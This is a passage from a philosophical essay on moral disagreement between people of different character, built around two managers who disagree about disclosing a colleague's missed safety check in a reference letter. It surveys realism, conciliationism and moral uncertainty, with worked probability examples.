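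It is less clear what Ben and Carla would have to argue about. *Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* objects that a disagreement of this kind never gives either person a reason to change her mind, although ordinary disagreements sometimes do. Kölbel also takes most of his examples from matters of taste, because he thinks the intuition is strongest there. Two friends who disagree about whether sardines are tasty can order different dishes, but the man's new colleagues will have to live with whichever letter the manager sends. An argument against realism also can't just assume that neither Ben nor Carla is at fault. Cohnitz and Marques explain in *Disagreements* that philosophers have inferred that a subject has no objective truths from the faultlessness of disagreements about it. A realist who accepts that inference will deny that Ben and Carla's disagreement is faultless.

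Expressivists say that moral statements express attitudes, such as approval, and do not describe moral facts. Ben opposes leaving out the lapse and Carla favours it, so they want incompatible things from managers. Character consists partly of such attitudes, so it is easy to see why it would affect moral judgement. Expressivists can also explain why people who apply moral words to quite different things still seem to disagree. R. M. Hare imagined groups of speakers who all used "good" to commend, but applied it to different people and actions on different grounds. He thought they would still be disagreeing when they argued about what was good, because they were commending different things.

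But incompatible wants are not enough for a moral disagreement. Two managers who want the same parking space can't both have it, but they may agree about who deserves it. Ben can also wonder whether he is wrong about the letter while having no doubt that he disapproves of leaving out the lapse, and an expressivist has to explain what he is wondering about.

Someone who holds any of these four views can accept that character explains why Ben and Carla disagree. To choose between the views, we have to decide whether people who disagree in this way contradict each other, and what it would mean for one of them to be mistaken.

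### Good character as a special ability

In 1987, William Tolhurst developed a more ambitious argument, which requires only possible disagreement. Suppose Ben is justified in believing that managers ought to mention the check. On Tolhurst's principles, nobody who is like Ben in every respect that matters to knowledge could then believe the opposite. But for any moral belief, there could be someone who has the same non-moral beliefs, reasons equally well and rejects it. If such a person is like Ben in every respect that matters to knowledge, Ben's belief is not justified. Carla comes close to being such a person. The argument also applies to beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, because we can imagine someone well informed and logical who sees nothing wrong with cruelty. If the argument works, no moral belief is justified on the realist understanding of moral beliefs. Tolhurst judged it inconclusive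 because he thought realists might be able to avoid its conclusion.

Realists could reply that the same evidence sometimes justifies more than one belief. Tolhurst thought they would do better to say that people have a special ability to detect moral truth, so two equally informed and logical people may not be equally able to know what is right. But he warned that realists who say this take on "a significant theoretical debt". They have to explain what the ability is and how it works, and he left open whether they can.

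Good character is an obvious candidate for explaining how some people recognize moral truths that others miss. It is less mysterious than a faculty of moral intuition, which, according to the critics of realism Enoch discusses, only names what needs explaining. We already have reason to think that people's lasting dispositions affect what they notice, so a realist could say that Ben's honesty lets him see a requirement that Carla misses.

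Someone could object that this is circular. Ben says we should trust his verdict because he has the better character, and his evidence is that Carla would leave out a missed safety check. Carla can argue in the same way that her verdict is right because she is a better friend, and cite her willingness to protect the man as evidence. A cruel captain could say that his readiness to hang a boy shows how well he understands discipline.

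Suppose two people carefully do the same long calculation and get different results. We conclude that at least one has made a mistake, even if we can't find it, because we already believe the calculation has one correct answer. Enoch thinks someone who is already a realist may likewise treat a moral disagreement as evidence that at least one person is mistaken. That seems right, provided she has other reasons for being a realist. But it doesn't tell her who is mistaken, and Ben needs to know that before he can appeal to his character.

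A better reply compares good character to expertise. A radiologist may see a tumour where most people see a grey smudge. We judge her skill partly by her verdicts, but this isn't viciously circular, because surgeons and laboratories can confirm many of them. That gives us reason to trust her about an X-ray nobody else has checked. We could similarly identify people of good character by their verdicts on undisputed cases, such as whether it is wrong to humiliate a trainee for fun. We could also look for signs that don't depend on agreeing with their moral views, such as whether they notice distress that others overlook, or whether their verdicts stay the same when they would gain by changing them.

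This breaks the circle in many cases, because we have reason to distrust the cruel captain and the greedy executor apart from what they say about the disputed case. It doesn't help much with Ben and Carla, who would both pass. Their agreement that cruelty is wrong doesn't show that either can tell how much loyalty should count in a reference, just as a doctor who is good at spotting broken legs may be poor at spotting early lung cancer. There is also no test that could settle the dispute about the letter the way a biopsy can settle a diagnosis. If the man misses another check, that won't prove Ben right, because both managers knew there was about a 2 per cent chance of it and disagreed about whether that was reason enough to mention the first.

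We could get rid of the disagreement by deciding that anyone who would leave out the check lacks good character. Enoch notices a similar trick in discussions of science. Some creationists reject the scientific method, but we can say that physicists agree about method if we refuse to count anyone who rejects it as a physicist. In physics, successful predictions at least give us a reason to trust the people we do count.

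*Epistemology Moral* (2014) describes a view on which moral knowledge is mainly a range of acquired abilities, like a competent speaker's command of a language. A competent speaker can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule, and we identify competent speakers partly by such verdicts. This is circular, but nobody objects, largely because the way competent speakers talk settles what is grammatical. If good people's verdicts settled what was right in the same way, moral truth would depend on people's dispositions, which realists deny. Two dialects can also have different rules without either being mistaken, so the comparison suits a relativist at least as well as a realist.

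A realist might reply that we can't show that our senses are reliable without relying on them, so it would be unfair to demand more of character. That is true, but we can also explain how light and the eye make sight possible, and Tolhurst asks realists for a similar explanation of how character helps people perceive moral truth. Realists can give one for some of what character does. Someone who cares about other people pays attention to them, and so learns more about what hurts them. If suffering matters morally, this explains why a kind person is likely to notice something that matters.

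It is much harder to explain why anyone's character would give honesty and loyalty the weights they really have. Carla can learn how much the man needs the job and how much his colleagues depend on safety checks by paying attention. She still has to decide which matters more, and it's unclear how being honest or loyal would make her better at finding an answer that was true independently of everyone's character. Tolhurst thought we should judge the hypothesis of a special ability as part of a whole theory, by asking whether realism that includes the ability explains moral life better than its rivals do. A realist might therefore accept leaving something about the ability unexplained if the rest of her theory is good enough.

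### What disagreement leaves the realist to explain

Enoch is a realist, and he thinks philosophers have conflated many different arguments from disagreement. He rejects some outright. It may be arrogant to tell people from another culture that they are wrong, but that is a reason for tact and doesn't affect whether they are wrong. Many ancient Greeks accepted slavery, but they could have been mistaken, so their acceptance doesn't show that there is no truth about slavery.

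Other arguments rest on assumptions that a realist denies. One holds that two people can disagree morally without any rational fault on either side, and concludes that there is no objective truth between them. Enoch asks what counts as a fault. If only inconsistency does, faultless moral disagreements are common, but cranks in physics can be consistent too, and that doesn't show that physics lacks objective truth. If every false belief counts, then calling both Ben and Carla faultless assumes that neither has a false moral belief. The arithmetic example shows why a committed realist needn't accept a standard in between. Enoch admits that the argument has some weight for someone who is undecided about realism and finds it implausible that either side is at fault. Many readers will find that implausible in the case of Ben and Carla.

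He also gives some weight to arguments like Mackie's, though he thinks realists have good explanations of their own, above all self-interest. It would be surprising, he says, if the American South had condemned slavery while the North defended it. Self-interest also helps to explain, in his view, why people disagree more about morality than about mathematics, where they usually have less at stake. This is persuasive about slavery, but neither Ben nor Carla has anything to gain. If many moral disagreements are like theirs, the realist will need a different explanation. The studies of personality don't measure how many are.

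The argument from disagreement may also refute itself. Philosophers disagree about moral realism, and about these very arguments, without any obvious ignorance or carelessness. If such disagreement showed that a question has no true answer, the question of whether the argument works would have no true answer either. Explaining moral disagreement by character rather than ways of life may not avoid this problem. If extraversion affects what people think about free will, as Feltz and Cokely reported, temperament may also affect who becomes a realist. One can reply, as Mackie did when he contrasted morality with science, that the argument has premises that apply only to morality. Pölzler (2020), in *Against overgeneralisation objections to the argument from moral disagreement*, also defends the argument against the charge that it would rule out objective truths in subjects such as physics and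 history.

Enoch thinks the most serious problem for a realist is to explain why our moral beliefs would tend to match moral truths that are independent of us. This problem doesn't depend on disagreement. Even if every manager in the world agreed with Ben, we could still ask how they had all come to believe something true. A realist also has to explain how words like "wrong" come to refer to objective moral properties. Disagreement makes both tasks harder because it rules out some of the easier answers. For example, a realist can't say that moral truths are obvious to anyone who understands them, because then the Greeks would have seen that slavery was wrong.

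Suppose Ben's belief about the letter is true, but his disagreement with Carla comes from character, and he would have agreed with her if a friend had once stood by him when he was in trouble. Some philosophers think that a belief is knowledge only if the person could not easily have formed a false one by the same method. Whether Ben's belief meets this condition depends on whether his character is part of his method. If it isn't, he could easily have reached Carla's false belief by the same method. If it is, Carla used a different method, so her mistake doesn't count against his. *New Route from Moral Disagreement to Moral Skepticism* proposes a related requirement called *adherence*. Roughly, someone who knows a truth would still believe it if things had gone slightly differently and it had still been true. Ben seems to fail this requirement, since he would not have held the belief if a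 friend had helped him a little more.

A realist can answer that everyone who knows anything has been lucky in some way, for instance in having good teachers. But when a pupil is lucky in her chemistry teacher, we can explain how the teacher learned chemistry. To say that Ben was lucky in his upbringing, the realist has to explain how the people who raised him, or the people they learned from, could have found out how much honesty matters.

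## Should disagreement with a person of different character lower one's confidence?

Suppose there is a right answer about whether managers in this position ought to mention the missed check, and Ben is 80 per cent confident that they ought to. Then he learns that Carla disagrees. She has the same facts, and he has always thought her sensible. He might become less confident, or he might decide that someone so loyal was bound to get this wrong.

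Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, describes a disagreement that almost everyone thinks should make the people involved less confident. Two friends often split restaurant bills, and when they have disagreed about the amount, each has been right equally often. Tonight one calculates $43 each and the other $49. They are *epistemic peers*, meaning that they are equally well placed to reach the truth about the question. *Conciliationism* is the view that when someone you have good reason to consider a peer disagrees with you, you should lower your confidence, perhaps until you have no opinion either way. Defenders of *steadfastness* think you may sometimes keep your view even when a peer disagrees.

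*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) defends a strict form of conciliationism, on which a peer's opinion deserves the same weight as your own. In one example, you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and you start out thinking you are equally good at it. Elga thinks it would be absurd to conclude that you were a much better judge just by comparing answers, without finding out which horses had won. Yet you could draw that conclusion if you could be 70 per cent sure that you were right whenever you disagreed.

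Some steadfast philosophers reply that it depends on who judged the evidence correctly. If Ben did, he may keep his view, and Carla should change hers. But each of them would take this as permission to keep their own view. As Elga points out, comparing answers with a friend doesn't tell you that you have judged better, even when you have.

### McGrath's argument

In 2008 Sarah McGrath used a similar idea to argue that many of our moral beliefs are not knowledge. On her definition, quoted in Lackey's *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), your belief is controversial if somebody denies it and you have no more reason to think that person mistaken than to think that you are. McGrath holds that controversial beliefs are not knowledge, and that our beliefs about subjects such as capital punishment and eating meat are controversial. If she is right, people in this position don't know whether capital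 punishment is wrong, even if their belief about it is true.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that we have no more reason to suspect our opponents of error than ourselves. King (2011) argues in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge* that this claim is poorly supported and probably false. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* argues, for example, that people who favour marriage equality and gender equality can now reasonably deny that their opponents are equally likely to be right. McGrath doesn't treat a lone dissenter as a peer, so her argument applies only where opinion is fairly evenly divided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research suggesting that several of the debates she had in mind have a clear majority view.

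Conciliationism also seems to require its own defenders to doubt it, since many able philosophers reject it. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin, 2025) notes that the view already has an "obituary", but argues that it can survive.

Ben's belief about the letter is controversial in McGrath's sense if he has no more reason to suspect Carla of error than to suspect himself. The tests for ignorance, bias and haste gave him no reason to suspect her more, so any such reason would have to come from her character.

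Peers, as usually defined, have the same evidence and are equally reliable. Ben and Carla have the same facts, but if the way a case strikes someone is itself evidence, they don't have all the same evidence. Sticker (2017), in *Peer-Disagreement about Restaurant Bills and Abortion*, adds that in ethics we often don't know what the other person counts as evidence. And if Aristotle was right that character affects how well people judge, Ben and Carla may not be equally reliable. On Elga's definition, Carla is Ben's peer if Ben thinks that, if they disagree, each is equally likely to be mistaken. This definition is easier to apply here because Ben only has to estimate how often she is right.

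### How far should Ben move?

Suppose Ben's 80 per cent is well founded, so that he is right on 80 of every 100 questions like this one. Suppose Carla is also right on 80, and that they judge independently, so that she does as well on the questions he gets wrong as on those he gets right. They are then both right on 64 questions and both wrong on 4. They disagree on the remaining 32, and each is right on 16 of those. So when Ben learns that Carla disagrees, his confidence should fall to 50 per cent.

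If Carla does no better than chance, Ben alone is right on 40 questions and Carla alone on 10. He is right in 40 of their 50 disagreements, so his confidence should stay at 80 per cent. The table gives other figures.

| How often Carla is right | Only Ben is right (of 100) | Only Carla is right (of 100) | Ben's new confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| 80% | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 65% | 28 | 13 | 68% |
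| 50% | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 40% | 48 | 8 | 86% |

In the last row, Carla's dissent makes Ben more confident. Elga accepts this result, because disagreement from someone who is usually wrong is a sign that you are right.

Independence matters more when other people join in. If Dan also disagrees with Ben, and is as reliable as Carla, Ben's confidence should fall from 50 per cent to 20. But if Dan only repeats what Carla advised him to write, his opinion adds nothing to hers. Anna agrees with Ben that managers should mention the check, and if she is equally reliable and reached her view independently, her support would raise his confidence from 50 per cent back to 80. *Conciliating to Avoid Moral Scepticism* (2023) argues that we can't accept this kind of support and ignore dissent, since we are entitled to much of our moral confidence only because other people agree with us.

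### Who decides how reliable Carla is?

Conciliationists hold that, in deciding how far to trust someone's opinion on a question, you should not rely on your own answer or on the reasoning that led you to it. David Christensen calls this principle *Independence*. Under this principle, Ben can't judge Carla a poor judge on the grounds that she would leave out the check and that leaving it out is wrong. Without the principle, anyone could dismiss a roomful of experts because they disagreed with him.

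Ben may use other information about Carla to decide how far to trust her judgement. If he knew that she can't think straight in hot weather, and she had judged the case during a heatwave, he could trust her less. But he can't call her loyalty a bias without assuming that he is right about how much friendship should affect what a manager writes, which is what they are arguing about. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, gives the example of a parent who thinks his daughter plays the violin very well. If we know that his fondness for her explains his opinion, we needn't change our own. His fondness differs from Carla's loyalty because it has no bearing on the question, which is how well his daughter plays.

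He could look at how well Carla has judged in the past, but then someone has to decide which of her judgments were right. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. When Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still has her views about whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain dying infants, and how important rights are in ethics. She thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. Beth presumably thinks the same about Ann. Since they don't consider each other peers, neither has to give up her view. Elga uses the example to answer the complaint that conciliationism would leave us with no opinions on controversial questions.

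Critics reply that this lets people dismiss anyone who disagrees with them often enough. Ann does seem to do what Elga wouldn't allow at the racetrack, because she grades Beth's answers against her own and then concludes that Beth is the worse judge. According to Vavova, Elga answers that if Ann set aside all her related views as well, there might be no fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is, and conciliationism would then have no implications for her case. That may mean Ann doesn't have to defer to Beth, but it gives her no reason to think Beth is unreliable.

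Differences of character are likely to produce groups of related disagreements like this one. Suppose Carla and Ben have discussed 50 moral questions and agreed about 42, but agreed about only 4 of the 10 that involved loyalty. If Ben judges her by his own answers, she is right about 84 per cent of moral questions and 40 per cent of questions about loyalty. He would lower his confidence in his view of the letter to 43 per cent if he used the first figure, but raise it to 86 per cent if he used the second. *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*, also by Mogensen, raises the general problem that it isn't obvious which questions to group together when judging someone's reliability.

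Mogensen considers disagreements in which two people have opposed moral intuitions, neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and neither can say anything more in support of their view. We rely on our own moral intuitions without first checking that they are reliable. Mogensen thinks it makes no difference that an intuition is one's own, so we should give other people's intuitions the same initial trust, without first checking their record. He concludes that if their intuitions conflict with ours and we can't find a fault on either side, we should suspend judgement. Richard Foley, by contrast, bases trust in other people on evidence that their minds are like ours. On his view, Carla's different character could be a reason to trust her less.

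If Mogensen is right, Ben can't discount Carla's intuition just because she is more loyal than he is. But Mogensen's argument may not apply to them yet, because it concerns disagreements in which neither person has anything more to say. Ben and Carla can still discuss what employers expect from a reference and what friends may ask of each other.

### How much moral doubt follows?

Vavova thinks conciliationism leads to much less moral scepticism than its critics fear. The more two people disagree about, the less common ground they have for judging each other's reliability. She compares three people who disagree with you about abortion. One shares all your other moral views, another disagrees with you about many moral questions, and the third, Clarisse, is a homicidal sociopath who disagrees with you about all of them. Your disagreement with the person who shares your other views should worry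 you most. You have no independent reason to think Clarisse is as likely as you to be right, so conciliationism doesn't require you to change your mind because of her.

King objected that you may need a good reason to think yourself better placed than Clarisse before you can dismiss her. Vavova replies that this requirement is too strong. She imagines Zelda, who disagrees with you about everything, including whether snow is white. You and Zelda would share no beliefs you could use to show that you were the better judge, so King's requirement would make you doubt everything. Vavova concludes that conciliationism mostly doesn't require us to doubt basic moral beliefs, such as that pain is bad, because few people deny them and we have no reason to consider those who do our peers. Conciliationism does require doubt about some harder questions, such as whether the death penalty is ever justified.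 She thinks we should have doubted our answers to those already, because the evidence is hard to assess and people are easily biased.

Kieran Setiya is less willing to accept conciliationism in ethics, where he thinks disagreement with peers is "more or less routine". In *Knowing Right from Wrong* (2012), he imagines a stranger who agrees with you about everything outside ethics but has shocking views about how to act, such as that people should be utterly selfish. If the stranger is your peer, conciliationism requires you to become agnostic about selfishness. Setiya thinks you should condemn his view instead. Vavova agrees, but says you never had reason to consider him a peer about morality. Setiya answers that if conciliationism can't determine how reliable the stranger is, it can't determine how confident you should be either, which is no better than scepticism. Vavova replies that conciliationism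 covers only one kind of evidence. Where it doesn't settle what to believe, your other reasons for thinking selfishness wrong may still justify that belief.

Setiya's example is persuasive because we have much better reason to think utter selfishness wrong than to think the stranger a good judge of it. Ben can't say the same about Carla, because he was only 80 per cent confident to begin with and he trusts her on most moral questions. She is much more like the person who shares all your views except one than like Clarisse. Ben may fairly rate her reliability somewhat lower on questions about loyalty if he has noticed her excusing friends in ways she later regretted. If he puts it at 65 per cent, his own confidence should still fall to 68 per cent. Carla should make the same kind of adjustment if she has noticed him being harsh in ways he later regretted.

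### If Ben had grown up differently

Even if Carla had never spoken up, Ben might doubt his view after thinking about where he got it. With a different upbringing he might have had her character, and then he would probably have shared her opinion of the letter. *The Archimedean Urge* gives the standard reply that a belief isn't false or unjustified just because its origin is contingent.

We can make the worry more precise by asking whether Ben's belief is *safe*, meaning that he could not easily have gone wrong by the same method. *Safety and Future Dependence* (Zhao 2025) discusses the view that only safe beliefs are knowledge. Someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time has a true belief but not knowledge, because if she had looked a minute later, she would have been wrong.

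Whether Ben's belief is safe depends, as before, on whether his character is part of his method. If we include it, his belief may be safe, because someone with Carla's character would have used a different method. But if we describe the method so narrowly that only Ben, on that afternoon, could have used it, then by the same standard the person who read the stopped clock also used a safe method, since looking at that clock at that moment gives the right time. Philosophers call this difficulty in choosing the right description the *generality problem*. *Modal Security* (2020) discusses it in connection with the idea that evidence undermines a belief only if it gives some reason to doubt the belief's safety or a related property.

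We count a radiologist's training as part of her method because other people can check her results. Ben has no comparable evidence about his upbringing, so he can't assume that counting his character as part of his method makes that method more reliable than Carla's.

Whether his belief is safe also depends on how easily he could have had her character. If only a completely different childhood would have given it to him, his belief may be safe even if his character isn't part of his method. If one kindness from a friend would have been enough, as in the last section's example, it is much harder to call the belief safe.

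In *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, Mogensen (2016) argues that if the influence of our background gives us reason to doubt a belief, it does so because of the importance of disagreement. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, whose communist family raised him as an egalitarian, imagined an identical twin who grew up in a politically moderate home and learned to tolerate some inequality. Cohen thought that such a twin should trouble him whether or not the twin existed. Roger White objected that a merely hypothetical opponent gives us no reason to doubt a belief, because disagreement is always possible.

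Mogensen defends Cohen with an odder version of the restaurant bill. You calculate that everyone owes $43, and you correctly foresee that your seventeen companions, all experts at mental arithmetic, are about to arrive at $45. Before they can, you use a ray gun to make them agree with you. You now have no more reason to trust your answer than if you had left them alone. Mogensen concludes that we should take account of a disagreement even when only something arbitrary has prevented it. On this view, it would make little difference to Ben if Carla had never worked at his firm, provided he knew what she would have said.

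This also suggests that Ben shouldn't lower his confidence once because Carla disagrees and again because he might have become like her, since both reasons concern the same opposing judgement. Thinking about his upbringing can still affect how reliable he considers her. If he had assumed she was careless, and then realized he would have agreed with her had they swapped childhoods, he would have lost a reason to consider her unreliable.

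### What Anna can learn

Anna should consider Ben's opinion as well as Carla's, even though she agrees with Ben about what to write, because both tell her that there is a moral conflict and she sees none. Suppose that before hearing from them she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a conflict, and that people like them report one in 80 per cent of cases where there is one and 30 per cent of cases where there isn't. Ben's report should raise her estimate to about 23 per cent, and Carla's, if it is independent, should raise it to about 44 per cent. If both are so scrupulous that they report a conflict in 70 per cent of cases where there is none, their two reports together should raise her estimate only to about 13 per cent.

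To treat Ben and Carla as over-scrupulous, Anna needs evidence from other cases, for instance that they agonize over whether to round up their expenses. Their disagreement with her isn't enough, because although McDowell's account implies that a clear-sighted person should expect others to see conflicts that don't exist, someone who is blind to a real conflict should also expect others to report it.

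*Persistent disagreement* describes a drawback of dismissing a peer's opinion too easily, which is that the disagreement then gives someone no reason to re-examine her own view or look for more evidence. Anna can ask Ben and Carla what they see instead of just taking their word for it. If the friendship never stood out to her, their answer may be all she needs to notice it. If she already lay awake thinking about it, they won't tell her anything new by mentioning it again. They might instead describe what it is like to lose a job because of a friend's letter, or ask whether she would feel she owed the man a phone call before sending the letter. If she finds that she would, she has a reason of her own to think the friendship counts.

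## How should someone act who is unsure which considerations count, or how much?

Suppose Carla has persuaded Ben to be less confident. He now thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that honesty matters more in the case of the letter, and a 40 per cent chance that loyalty does. He still has to send the employer something. Ben faces *moral uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what matters morally, or how much, rather than about the facts.

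In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) ask how people who are unsure in this way should choose. They call one option more *appropriate* than another if a rational and conscientious person with the same beliefs would prefer it. Having a word other than "right" is useful because Ben may be unable to find out which letter is right but still able to choose sensibly given his beliefs.

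### Weighting views by their probability

The simplest rule is to act on the moral view you find most likely. Under this rule, Ben should mention the missed check. But the result depends on how he counts views. Suppose he notices that the 60 per cent he gives to honesty covers three slightly different views about why it matters, and he gives each 20 per cent. He should mention the check according to all three, but loyalty, at 40 per cent, is now his most likely view, so under the rule he should leave the check out. He can avoid this problem by choosing whichever letter is most likely to be right.

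That still ignores how wrong each letter might be. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a doctor with one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. The whole dose would give the woman 50 units of welfare or the chimpanzee 100, and splitting it would give them 49 each. The doctor thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and that it doesn't count at all. Splitting the dose is slightly worse than the best option on either view (49 instead of 50, or 98 instead of 100), but giving it all to one patient risks a grave wrong. Splitting seems sensible even though it has no chance of being the best choice, so both of these rules get the case wrong.

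MacAskill and colleagues therefore recommend maximising *expected choiceworthiness*. The choiceworthiness of an option, on a given moral view, is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that view is correct. The expected choiceworthiness of an option A is the average across views, weighted by their probabilities:

EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + …

Here p₁ is the person's credence (degree of confidence) in the first view and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that view, and likewise for the other views. Splitting the dose scores (0.5 × 49) + (0.5 × 98) = 73.5, while giving it all to either patient scores 50.

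Suppose Ben thinks that 1 unit is at stake in the letter if honesty matters more, and 3 units if loyalty does.

| | Honesty matters more (0.6) | Loyalty matters more (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the check | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Leave it out | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |

The rule favours leaving the check out, even though Ben thinks honesty is more likely to prevail. People reason similarly when they insure a house they don't expect to burn down.

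### Comparing the stakes, or bargaining instead

With these probabilities, the rule favours Carla's letter whenever the stake for loyalty is more than 1.5 times the stake for honesty. Ben therefore needs a reason for choosing 3 rather than, say, 1.4. He can use the honesty view to rank leaving out the check as less serious than lying about it, and the loyalty view to rank mentioning it as worse than forgetting a birthday. But he can't use either to compare a wrong on one view with a wrong on the other.

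Ben might look for something that both views value equally, such as keeping a promise to a stranger. If leaving out the check is as bad as breaking one such promise on the honesty view, and mentioning it is as bad as breaking three on the loyalty view, the ratio is one to three. But two complete moral theories may not agree on anything that could serve as a unit. Ben could instead rescale each view so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. Mentioning the check then scores 0.6 overall and leaving it out scores 0.4, which reverses the recommendation in favor of mentioning it. This method prevents a view from having more influence just because it assigns higher stakes, but it also ignores Ben's belief that more is at stake for loyalty.

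Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, defend a rule that doesn't need the comparison. Each view gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. Bostrom (2009) had proposed this as a metaphor he did not think was exactly right. Ben's parliament has 60 delegates for honesty and 40 for loyalty. If the delegates can only choose between two letters and have nothing else to trade, the honesty delegates win, however much is at stake for loyalty.

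Suppose the delegates can also choose the letter that mentions the missed check and explains that the man's parent was dying that week, and that this letter scores 0.9 on the honesty view and 2 on the loyalty view. In Newberry and Ord's proposal, the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, with each letter's chance equal to its share of the votes, although the letter with the most votes will actually win. Without a deal, the honesty delegates can expect a score of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and the loyalty delegates 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Both groups do better with the new letter, so they have reason to agree on it.

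Expected choiceworthiness also favours the new letter, which scores (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 2) = 1.34. If the letter always preserves two thirds of what loyalty has at stake, it scores highest whether that stake is a quarter of honesty's, four times honesty's, or anything in between. So if Ben can find a good compromise, he may not need to know exactly how the two stakes compare.

The parliament's majority votes can run in a circle. Suppose Ben divides his confidence equally among three views. On the first, it is best to mention the check plainly, next best to explain it, and worst to leave it out. On the second, explaining is best, then leaving out, then mentioning plainly. On the third, leaving out is best, then mentioning plainly, then explaining, because a family death is more private than a lapse at work. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer mentioning plainly to explaining, two thirds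 prefer explaining to leaving out, and two thirds prefer leaving out to mentioning plainly, so Ben's choice would depend on which two letters he compared. Newberry and Ord concede that a parliament which takes decisions one at a time can also produce a series of choices that is worse, on every view, than some other series. It could avoid this by considering all of a person's future decisions together, but nobody could carry that out. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2024) uses bargaining theory to make the idea of a parliament more precise.

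### Where character comes in

Ben's character could have affected every number in his table. His attachment to honesty may explain why he gives it 0.6, where Carla might give it 0.4. If he had never depended on a friend's discretion, he might have put the stake for loyalty at 1.2 units instead of 3. Leaving the check out would then score only 0.48, and by the same rule he should mention it. Two people can therefore apply the rule correctly and still send different letters.

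Character also affects which views are in the table. Anna gives loyalty no weight and no probability, so her table has a single column, in which mentioning the check scores 1 and leaving it out scores 0. She can't tell from the result that a consideration may be missing. However much would be at stake if friendship did count, multiplying it by zero gives zero. The other rules don't help either, since a view with no probability can't be her most likely one and gets no delegates in parliament.

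If McDowell is right about silencing and friendship gives Anna no reason here, she is correct to give it zero weight. But she would also give it zero weight if she were unable to see that the friendship mattered.

The Anna who lay awake and rejected the claims of friendship can at least ask whether she should be so certain. MacAskill and colleagues cite research in which people who said they were 98 per cent sure of something were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. The questions were not moral ones, but there is little reason to expect people to judge their own certainty better in ethics. Questioning her certainty is less useful to the Anna who never thought about the friendship, because she has no opinion about it to doubt.

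### Making room for what others see

Anna could reserve some probability for considerations that other people report but she does not see. She has to do this before she hears the reports, because under the usual rule for updating probabilities, a probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever evidence she receives.

Even a small doubt can change what she does. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that loyalty matters more, and she accepts Ben's figures for the stakes. Mentioning the check plainly then scores 0.9, leaving it out scores 0.3, and the letter that explains the circumstances scores (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 2) = 1.01. She would therefore still tell the employer about the lapse, but she would also mention the dying parent.

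But anyone who claims to see something can exploit this reserve. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, describes a father who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he already taught her twin brother. He has heard a speaker say that teaching women to drive is gravely wrong, and he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that this is true. If he thinks that breaking his promise would be wrong by 5 units, he multiplies by 0.9 and gets 4.5. If the speaker persuades him that 50 units would be at stake on the other side, he multiplies by 0.1 and gets 5, so under the rule he should break his promise. The speaker can always make the wrong sound worse, even without a better argument. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*, because a view can determine a decision even when it is unlikely, provided that enough would be at stake if it were true.

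A parliament limits the speaker's influence by giving him ten delegates in a hundred, however grave he says the matter is. The father could also cap the stakes he will accept from anyone. But another of Harman's cases raises a problem for such limits. A slaveholder in the early 1800s beats the people he enslaves when he thinks they have worked too little. He is 90 per cent sure that he is morally required to do this, and gives 10 per cent to the abolitionists' claim that it is deeply wrong. The view he thinks unlikely has enormous stakes and is true, so a limit that stopped the speaker from swaying the father might also stop the abolitionists from swaying the slaveholder.

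These two cases differ in what the abolitionists and the speaker are pointing to, so no limit on numbers can separate them. The abolitionists can tell the slaveholder to look at the people he is beating. The speaker has no comparable harm to show the father and doesn't dispute any non-moral facts. Anna should therefore treat her reserve partly as a reason to look again, with Carla's help. If Anna still sees nothing, she may reasonably lower the reserve, though someone blind to friendship would also see nothing the second time.

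Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, doubts that other people's moral opinions should affect someone like Anna at all. He discusses D. Moller's example of a medical school dean who must choose between two research plans. Four of the dean's ten ethics advisers think the more convenient plan is a moral catastrophe, and the other six think both are permissible. Weatherson argues that if the four know something about the plan's effects that the dean doesn't, he should listen to them because of those effects, but if they merely hold a different philosophical theory, their opinion should not influence him. This leaves out the possibility that Carla has no new facts and no theory but draws Anna's attention to something Anna already knew and had never taken to matter.

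### Does moral uncertainty change what anyone ought to do?

Weatherson holds that nobody has to hedge against being wrong about morality. He contrasts this with uncertainty about facts. A woman baking a cake who isn't sure whether an unmarked bottle contains sweetener or arsenic would act wrongly if she used it, even if it contained sweetener. But he thinks a woman who is almost sure, correctly, that eating steak is permissible does nothing wrong by eating it. By the same reasoning, Ben should write whichever letter is in fact right, and his 60 per cent confidence has no bearing on which one that is.

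He argues, in part, that the obvious principle against taking moral risks defeats itself. Under this principle, it is wrong to do anything that might be wrong when you have an alternative that is certainly permissible. Suppose someone is sure of the principle, knows she could eat vegetables, and is nearly sure that eating meat is permissible. She can work out that eating meat is wrong for her, so she can't be nearly sure that it is permissible. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this result by separating what is appropriate from what is right. The doctor can know that splitting the dose is slightly wrong and still choose it, without having to change her mind about chimpanzees.

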